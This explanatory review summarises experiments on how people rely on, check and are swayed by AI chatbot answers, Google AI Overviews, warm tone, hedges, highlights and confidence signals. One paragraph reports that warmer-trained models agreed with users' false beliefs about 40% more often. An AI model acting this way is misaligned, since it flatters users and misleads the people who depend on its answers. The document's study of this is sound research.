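| More trust in chatbots | More accurate | Less accurate |
| Felt familiar with the topic | More accurate | Less accurate |
| Thought the question was hard for a chatbot | Less accurate | More accurate |
| Knew more AI terms, such as "hallucination" | No clear difference | More accurate |

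Yazan and colleagues suggest that checking one AI tool against another can be a good strategy. The evidence is weak because participants chose their own sources, and those who consulted a second chatbot may have been more careful or better at phrasing questions.

The researchers' own results fit better with a difference between people than with a benefit from using a second AI tool. People who generally used more AI sources were clearly more accurate than other people, but the estimated effect was zero when the researchers tested whether a given person was more accurate on the questions where they used more of them. If the second tool had been correcting people's mistakes, they should have done better on the questions where they used it.

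The top row of the table is another reason for caution, because visits to other AI sources were associated with higher accuracy mainly when the first chatbot was right. A second AI tool may have reassured people that a correct answer was correct, which would reduce underreliance, but there is little sign that it helped them catch errors.

The choice of questions may explain why ordinary pages did so badly. The researchers looked for questions on which sources conflict, then used the most common wrong answer in the search results as the chatbot's wrong answer. Opening more pages can do as much harm as good on such questions. Someone who checked "French Guiana" could easily find a table with French Guiana at the top and conclude that the chatbot was right. The same search could also lead someone to abandon a correct answer of Suriname.

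Other chatbots could also get these trick questions wrong, but not every time. The researchers note that chatbots usually answer one of them correctly, which asks what single man-eating animal has killed the most people. The correct answer is a tigress, but a careless reading of the question leads to the mosquito. A second chatbot that interpreted the question correctly could help more than a page that only contained the relevant words. The extension didn't record what any page or chatbot showed people, so this explanation is untested.

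Most factual errors in AI answers aren't repeated across the web. If a chatbot gives the wrong cargo space for a car, the manufacturer's page will usually have the right figure, and anyone who opens it has a good chance of noticing the difference. The experiment therefore shows that ordinary search offers little protection when the web is misleading in the same way as the AI, but search may still help users catch mistakes that only the AI makes.

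Searching can also make people believe something false in other settings. Yazan and colleagues cite five experiments by Aslett and others in which searching online to check a false or misleading news article raised the probability of rating it true by 18% to 22%. In *Exploring User Behavior and Validation Proficiency*, a much smaller study, Huang and Hong had 15 people judge ChatGPT's answers with and without web search results. The search results didn't consistently make people more accurate, but they made people view the answers more favourably.

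One reason may be how people decide they have checked enough. In their comments, participants in the six-question experiment most often said they looked for agreement between sources. The chatbot's answer was always the first source they saw, so a single page that agreed with it could seem like confirmation. People who start with a search have no answer to confirm and may notice sooner that the pages disagree.

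### Does a friendly tone make people less careful?

Yazan and colleagues also randomly gave half the participants a "warm" chatbot. It opened with "Amazing question!", used emojis, and ended by offering to explore the topic further. The researchers had the chatbot rewrite its neutral answers in this style, so the facts were the same.

People agreed with wrong answers more often when the chatbot was warm (p = 0.03). A typical person would agree with a wrong answer to a typical question an estimated 53% of the time with the warm chatbot and 35% with the neutral one. Only seven people mentioned the chatbot's tone when they explained how they had decided whether to trust it, and four of them disliked the tone.

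Warmth raised agreement with the chatbot's right answers by almost as much as with its wrong ones, though the effect on right answers just missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.057). These results don't support the researchers' claim that warmth matters particularly when the chatbot is wrong because people are less certain then. A simpler explanation is that warmth made people slightly more likely to agree in general. That would help them when the chatbot is right and hurt them when it is wrong, which is consistent with the lack of a significant effect on overall accuracy.

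A later experiment by the same team casts more doubt on the effect. In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) asked 407 people whether an imaginary city should approve a budget that experts had recommended for the risks of a flood barrier. An AI assistant then argued against the experts. Most people who had first approved the budget changed their minds, but neither a warm tone nor explanations tailored to their job or hobbies had a detectable effect on how many did. The neutral assistant without tailored explanations shifted people's confidence in the experts the most. The question had no correct answer, so this isn't a direct repeat of the first experiment, but it suggests that people will follow an AI even without a warm tone or tailored explanations.

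Warmth may do more harm by changing the answers themselves. According to the University of Oxford's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* (2026), models trained to be warmer had error rates 10 to 30 percentage points higher on tasks such as giving medical advice. They were also around 40% more likely to agree with users' false beliefs. The six-question experiment couldn't detect this kind of harm, because its warm and neutral chatbots gave the same answers.

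### What people do when Google shows a summary

The best evidence about everyday behaviour comes from a field experiment by Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*. In January and February 2026, 1,065 people in the United States installed a browser extension that recorded their Google searches for two weeks. The extension randomly assigned 396 of them to see Google as usual and 374 to see it without AI Overviews, with the ordinary results moved up to fill the gap. Over 95% of people in both groups either noticed no change or weren't sure. The remaining 295 people got Google's AI Mode for every search.

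Google produced an AI Overview for about 42% of searches. The extension recorded when it hid an Overview, so Agarwal and Sen could compare the same kinds of search in both groups.

| | AI Overview shown | AI Overview hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks to other websites per search | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Searches with no such click | 72% | 54% |
| Clicks per search when the Overview was at the top of the page | 0.32 | 0.60 |
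| Clicks per search when it was lower down | 0.68 | 0.69 |

AI Overviews reduced clicks to other websites by about 38%. Clicks on advertisements and the number of searches didn't change noticeably. For searches that produced no Overview, the two groups clicked about equally often (0.63 and 0.66 times per search), as expected if the Overviews caused the drop.

The links inside the Overviews didn't make up for the loss. In an article for the website ProMarket, which gives slightly larger effects, Agarwal and Sen report that these links drew about 8% of all clicks. People therefore opened a cited page about once for every 10 to 33 Overviews they saw, depending on whether "all clicks" covers every search or only those with an Overview. So people rarely use the links as a check, as in the six-question experiment.

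The whole drop in clicks came from Overviews at the top of the page, where more than 80% of them appeared. Moving them down might not bring the clicks back, because Google chooses the position and may put Overviews lower down for searches where people want to visit a website anyway. Researchers would have to vary the position at random to find out.

The drop in clicks was larger for people over 37 and for those comfortable using AI tools. People with AI Mode were less satisfied and clicked even less, an average of 0.36 times per search, compared with 0.52 for people with ordinary Google (counting searches with and without an Overview). But many people in the AI Mode group quit or found ways to get around the extension, so those who remained may not be typical.

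Hiding the Overviews made no difference to how satisfied people were with Google, how easy they found it to get information, or how good they thought the information was. Agarwal and Sen interpret this as a sign that Overviews reduce visits to websites without measurably improving the search experience.

*AI Summaries and Online Search Behavior* (2026), the plan that Agarwal and Sen registered before the experiment, lists clicks, scrolling, time spent and people's opinions of their searches as the outcomes. Nobody checked whether participants ended up with correct information, so none of this shows whether people made better or worse decisions.

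Fewer clicks could mean that users catch fewer errors, but many of the lost clicks were probably not attempts to check anything. Someone who wants to know when a shop closes may click only because the answer isn't on the results page. If the Overview gives the right time, they lose nothing by not clicking. Users can also check an Overview without clicking by reading the extracts below it. Even without an Overview, more than half of these searches ended with no visit to another website, so people using traditional search often read and compare much less than they could.

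### Does it matter whether the summary comes first?

Most AI Overviews appear at the top of the page. *First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a summary has more influence when people read it first. The study asked 278 people in the United States to imagine buying a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and garbage bags for a friend. Participants first read each product's Amazon description. Half then read an AI summary of customer reviews, followed by four actual reviews. The other half read the reviews before the summary. After each step, participants rated the product and their likelihood of buying it on five-point scales.

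The researchers took Amazon's real summaries and made a positive and a negative version of each by reversing the judgements, so that "easy to use" became "difficult to use". They paired each version with either four positive reviews or four negative ones, so the summary contradicted the reviews in half of the cases.

On average, the summary moved people's ratings about 0.9 points in its direction when it came before the reviews, and about 0.4 points when it came after them. The reviews had about the same influence whether they came first or second. When the summary and the reviews disagreed, people moved further towards the reviews.

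Most of the summaries' influence came from the negative ones. The researchers estimate that a negative summary lowered ratings by about 1.5 points when it came first, while a positive one raised them by only 0.3. People may give more weight to negative information, as earlier research on reviews suggests. But participants had just read the seller's description, so many probably already liked the product and had little room to raise their rating.

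People also underestimated how much the summaries affected them. They ranked the summary as more helpful than the reviews in about 16% of cases, but it had moved their ratings more than the reviews did in 27% to 28% of cases. Someone who says they ignore AI summaries may still have formed a first impression from one.

The experiment measured opinions, so it can't show which order leads to better choices. The researchers deliberately made many of the summaries misleading, and in those cases people were right to give more weight to the reviews. The effect of order could also be reasonable, because a summary tells people little new if they have just read the reviews, while reviews add detail to a summary.

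The results are still partly encouraging, because they show that people will revise a first impression when they read something that contradicts it. However, Wang and colleagues showed everyone the reviews. On Google, people have to scroll down or click, and they click less often when a summary is at the top. The people who most need a correction may be those who stop after reading the summary.

If Google put its summaries below the ordinary results, fewer people would probably be misled by wrong summaries and fewer helped by correct ones. Nobody has yet tested the net effect by randomly varying the order and counting correct decisions.

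## Can an answer warn users when to check it?

In the six-question experiment by Yazan and colleagues, people checked right answers about as often as wrong ones. The same amount of checking would have caught more errors if the answers had included some sign of which ones to check. Researchers have tested coloured highlights, hedged wording, explanations and links as possible signs. Coloured highlights more than doubled accuracy on a hard comparison between two cars, but the researchers had made sure the highlights fell on the errors. Wrong answers from current models often express high confidence, so real warnings are likely to be less reliable.

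### Colouring the doubtful numbers

Spatharioti and colleagues ran a second experiment to see whether colours could reduce overreliance. They paid 120 people in the United States $5 each to compare three pairs of SUVs using LLM-based search, by the same ratio as before. The first two pairs were routine, and the third was the Toyota 4Runner and the GMC Terrain.

An LLM writes its answer in small pieces of text called tokens, calculating a probability for each possible next token. If it writes "47.2" after giving "47" a probability of 40%, the other 60% went to alternatives, which may include other cargo figures. The researchers coloured a measurement red if its probability was 50% or less and green if it was higher. They used only the probability of the digits before the decimal point, or of the digits after it for numbers below one, such as 0.248. They used GPT-3, an older model than the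 one in the first experiment, because these probabilities weren't available for GPT-3.5.

One group saw red and green, another saw only red, and a third saw plain text. All three did well on the routine pairs.

| | No colours | Red and green | Red only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on the hard pair | 26% | 58% | 53% |
| Queries on the hard pair | 2.2 | 3.6 | 3.0 |
| Rating of reliability (1 to 5) | 4.1 | 4.0 | 3.8 |
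| Rating of the search experience (1 to 5) | 4.2 | 3.7 | 3.9 |

Both coloured versions did significantly better than plain text (p < 0.01 and p = 0.02). With about 40 people in each group, the five-point gap between the two coloured versions is a difference of about two people, so it isn't clear that the green helped. People rated the coloured versions slightly lower, but none of those differences was significant.

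The colours worked by prompting a second search. This was clearest among people who began by asking the tool to compare both cars on both dimensions at once. The first answer to that question was right on the second pair and wrong on the third. Without colours, only two of the 19 people who began this way asked a meaningful follow-up question on either pair. With colours, 5 of 24 people (21%) followed up on the second pair and 15 of 31 (48%) on the third, so the colours led to a few more needless checks and many more useful ones. Both groups that saw colours took longer on the hard pair, and people who saw red and green were also slightly slower on the routine pairs.

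#### Why the warnings were so reliable

The researchers put the correct measurements in GPT-3's hidden instructions for every query except the first one about the third pair, which was the hard one. Most figures for the routine pairs were therefore correct and shown in green. The first answer about the hard pair often contained a mistake, shown in red, and anyone who asked again got the correct figures.

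In ordinary use, a model can give a high probability to a wrong figure, which would then appear in green, and a second query to the same model can repeat the mistake. The experiment therefore shows how much a good signal could help, but not that such a signal exists. Spatharioti and colleagues acknowledge that token probabilities don't necessarily match how often a model is right, and that training a model on people's preferences can make the mismatch worse.

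More than 40% of people in each coloured group still chose the wrong car, compared with 74% of those who saw no colours. Red and green lowered the share by 32 percentage points, preventing about 43% of the wrong choices people would otherwise have made.

#### Signals nobody had arranged

*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* tested real signals from a model, with less encouraging results. The 192 participants answered eight difficult medical questions with the help of GPT-4o-mini's answers, half of which were wrong. One group saw individual words shaded by token probability, much like the red figures in the car experiment. Another saw a score for each step of the reasoning, a third saw one score for the whole answer, and a fourth saw no scores.

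The shaded words made people agree with the AI more often. The scores for each step made people less likely to search the web or use the links provided. No version reliably improved accuracy. The researchers think this may be because the questions were so hard. Another possible reason is that they chose the questions to balance high and low uncertainty as well as right and wrong answers, so the scores may have been little help in identifying wrong answers.

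Highlights can also make people trust an AI's answers less, whether they mark high or low confidence. In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) found this effect after showing AI Overviews and ordinary search results to 4,927 people in the United States. The experiment measured trust, not decisions, but if high-confidence highlights make people doubt right answers, they could increase underreliance.

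### Hedged wording

A tool can also express doubt in words. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested this with 404 people, who answered eight yes-or-no medical questions and could use any source they liked. Three groups saw answers from Microsoft's Copilot, four right and four wrong. One group saw the answers without hedges. For the other two, half of the answers opened with a hedge, which was in the first person for one group ("I'm not sure, but it seems…") and in general terms for the other ("There is uncertainty, but it seems…").

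The fourth group got no AI answers and reported searching the web for about 93% of the questions, so it is similar to a traditional search group. The table shows the researchers' estimates of how often people answered correctly.

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 77.9% | 64.7% |
| AI that never hedged | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| First-person group, answers with a hedge | 89.2% | 52.0% |
| First-person group, answers without one | 92.2% | 43.6% |
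| General group, answers with a hedge | 83.1% | 48.0% |
| General group, answers without one | 94.8% | 32.8% |

Compared with no AI, the AI that never hedged raised users' accuracy by about 11 points when it was right and lowered it by about 32 points when it was wrong. At those rates, it would have needed to be right about 75% of the time for its users to be as accurate as people who searched for themselves. An AI with first-person hedges on half of its answers would have needed to be right about 57% of the time. Both thresholds are rough, because the estimates could be off by several points and the researchers hadn't planned to split the results this way.

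People also took longer with the AI that never hedged, averaging 2.1 minutes per question compared with 1.6 minutes without AI.

Kim and colleagues placed the hedges at random, so a hedge gave no information about whether an answer was wrong. The hedges helped anyway, because the AI was wrong half the time and extra doubt was often justified. In the first-person group, people reported searching the web for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of the others. When a wrong answer had no hedge, they also did better than people who never saw hedges, which suggests the hedges made them more careful in general.

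Random hedges could make people's decisions less accurate if the AI were right more often. In the general group, a hedge lowered people's accuracy by 11.7 points when the AI's answer was right and raised it by 15.2 points when the answer was wrong. If the AI were right 90% of the time, adding this hedge to a randomly chosen answer would lower the chance of a correct decision by about nine points, and the first-person hedge would lower it by about two. Higher accuracy on unhedged answers might offset part of this loss. People in both groups were especially accurate on right answers that had no hedge, perhaps because those answers looked more certain by comparison.

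People who take a hedge for a legal formality have little reason to check the answer. Just over half of those who saw hedges thought the AI had been unable to answer the question, for example because it had found conflicting information. A few thought it was avoiding liability or following a rule against giving medical advice. First-person hedges also made people less willing to use the tool (2.9 out of 5, compared with 3.3 without hedges), which gives companies a reason to leave them out.

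### Explanations, links and contradictions

An explanation could act as a warning if it let people see that the reasoning was bad. For *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people eight factual questions, each with two possible answers. Participants saw an AI answer to every question, with or without an explanation and with or without three links. They could open the links but weren't supposed to do their own searches. Half of the AI's answers were wrong.

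| The answer came with | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 67.2% | 21.8% |
| An explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% |
| Links | 73.4% | 31.8% |
| An explanation and links | 79.9% | 23.1% |

Explanations made people more likely to accept the answer whether it was right or wrong. Links helped in both cases, so they were better for telling right answers from wrong ones. But the best format depends on how often the AI is right. In this experiment, the AI was right half the time, and people were most accurate with links alone (53% on average). If the AI had been right 90% of the time and people had responded the same way, their accuracy would have been 74% with an explanation and links, and 69% with links alone.

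These percentages are all low because Kim and colleagues chose questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong. When the AI gave only an answer, participants agreed with it more often when it was wrong (78%) than when it was right (67%). People should catch more errors on questions where the correct answer sounds more plausible.

Links helped mainly those who opened them. When the AI was wrong, people were right 37% of the time if they opened a link and 24% if they didn't. People who open links may be more careful in other ways, so the links may not explain the whole difference. Even those who opened a link usually chose wrongly when the AI was wrong, although the linked pages were mostly accurate. Participants opened a link for about a quarter of the answers that had any, far more often than in the six-question experiment, where they could search for themselves, but 189 of the 308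 never opened one.

Links can also reassure people without helping them. Li and Aral found that broken or invented links increased trust in AI answers about as much as real ones did. Showing the search results themselves may work better, because people can read them without clicking. *Catch Me if You Search* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found in an experiment with 560 people that showing search results next to an AI answer made people rate false answers as less accurate, without lowering their ratings of true ones. About nine in ten of the sets of results contained the correct answer.

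Some explanations gave users a reason to check the answer because they contradicted themselves. This was true of three of the 12 explanations that Kim and colleagues used for wrong answers, and none of the 12 for right answers. One claimed that more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, which makes Brazil's share about half. When the answer was wrong, people were right 30% of the time if the explanation contradicted itself and 17% of the time if it was consistent. Most people still accepted the wrong answer even when its explanation was contradictory. With only three such explanations, the difference between 30% and 17% could partly be due to the questions themselves.

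### Arguments on both sides

If an explanation persuades people because it argues for only one side, adding the other side might help. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested this on maths, physics and chemistry problems from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants were high school graduates, who could follow the explanations but would struggle to solve the problems. Each participant judged whether eight answers from the model DeepSeek R1 were correct, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgment. Half of the answers were wrong.

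The researchers compared five formats, with 25 people in each group. One group saw only the answer. The other four also saw either the model's full reasoning (the long text it produces before answering), a summary of that reasoning, an argument for the answer, or arguments both for and against it.

| Format | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
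| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6 |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15 |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 21 |
| Full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21 |

In Palod and colleagues' study, the full reasoning helped people tell right answers from wrong ones as well as the two-sided arguments did. It got people to accept more right answers while barely changing how often they accepted wrong ones. Even the one-sided argument did better than no explanation. These results don't support the paper's conclusion that only the two-sided arguments really helped. People who saw the two-sided arguments accepted wrong answers least often, but each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so the seven-point advantage over the answer alone could easily be chance.

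As in Si and colleagues' fact-checking experiment, two-sided arguments work less well when the model is usually right. The figures in the table imply that if DeepSeek's answers had been right 90% of the time, people would have judged 72% of them correctly with the full reasoning and 66% with two-sided arguments. Two-sided arguments are therefore most useful when users already have a reason to doubt an answer.

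People's opinions are a poor guide to which format works. In 83% of cases, they said the one-sided argument helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, compared with 57% for the full reasoning. But a different model had written the one-sided arguments afterwards, so those arguments couldn't show how DeepSeek R1 had reached its answers.

### What a good warning is worth

A model's confidence is well calibrated if it matches how often the model is right. For example, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence should be correct. To be a useful warning, the confidence also has to be lower on wrong answers than on right ones. A model that is right 90% of the time and always reports 90% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but users can't tell from that number which answers to check.

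Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, 100 of them wrong, and puts a warning on half of the wrong answers and on 50 right ones. Users follow every answer without a warning and check the rest with traditional search, which gives them the right result 93% of the time. They make 850 correct decisions on the unmarked answers and 93 on the marked ones. Their accuracy is 94.3%, compared with 90% if they followed every answer and 93% if they used traditional search for everything.

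The drawback is 50 needless checks. At the speeds in the first car experiment, these would take almost three hours in total, adding about ten seconds to the average decision. With all checks included, the average decision would take 1.9 minutes, compared with 3.4 minutes for traditional search alone.

Most of the benefit depends on the model putting warnings on the answers that are likely to be wrong. If it put the same number of warnings on randomly chosen answers, they would mark only ten errors, and accuracy would rise to just 90.3%. People also have to act on the warnings. If they checked only half of the marked answers, roughly the share of people who followed up on the hard car pair, accuracy would be about 92%, still slightly below traditional search.

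Warnings like these become less useful as models improve. The table keeps the other assumptions the same, so warnings still appear on 10% of answers and catch half of the errors.

| Model accuracy | Wrong answers marked | Right answers marked | Decision accuracy with warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50 | 50 | 94.3% |
| 95% | 25 | 75 | 96.8% |
| 99% | 5 | 95 | 98.8% |

With the most accurate model, the warnings make decisions slightly worse. The answers marked with a warning are right 95% of the time, but checking them with an ordinary search gives the right answer only 93% of the time. Users who trust the search over the model therefore replace more right answers than they correct wrong ones. A very accurate model needs to give fewer warnings, and its users need a better way to check than an ordinary search.

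### How well models signal their own errors

Recent tests suggest that the confidence models express is often a poor guide to their errors. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, July 2026) asked 15 leading models to give the probability that each of their answers was right. It scored them by the square of the difference between that probability and the result, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower scores are better. An answer given with 90% confidence scores 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong. Several models with reasonable accuracy scored worse than a baseline of calibrated random guessing. The most accurate model wasn't the best calibrated, so choosing the model that makes the fewest errors doesn't guarantee the best warnings.

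*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested models from six companies. In the part of the test with buried evidence, the models gave 167 wrong answers with a numerical confidence, and 72% of these had a confidence of 80 or more out of 100. That share fell to about 50% under a provisional rescoring that counted fewer answers as wrong. A warning on every answer with a confidence below 80 would therefore have missed about half to three quarters of the errors. The models also used the scale differently. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol put almost all of its answers between 90 and 100, which leaves little room to mark the doubtful ones, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 used the lower levels more.

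Part of the problem is how models put uncertainty into words. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) compared models' stated confidence with their token probabilities, which determined the colours in the car experiment. The worst failures came when the probabilities were spread over several possible answers but the model still expressed high confidence in the one it gave. Token probabilities might therefore make better warnings than a model's stated confidence, at least on some questions.

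Models' internal activity may be an even better guide to whether an answer is right. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found a pattern in this activity that tracked correctness fairly well but was almost unrelated to the confidence the models expressed. Using this pattern to adjust the expressed confidence made it match the models' accuracy much better.

Training can also help a model signal which answers to check. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026), a model initially gave high confidence to most of its answers, right or wrong. After training, it gave much lower confidence to its wrong answers, and its reasoning was no less accurate. Without such training, a model asked how sure it is may give a high number even when its answer is wrong.
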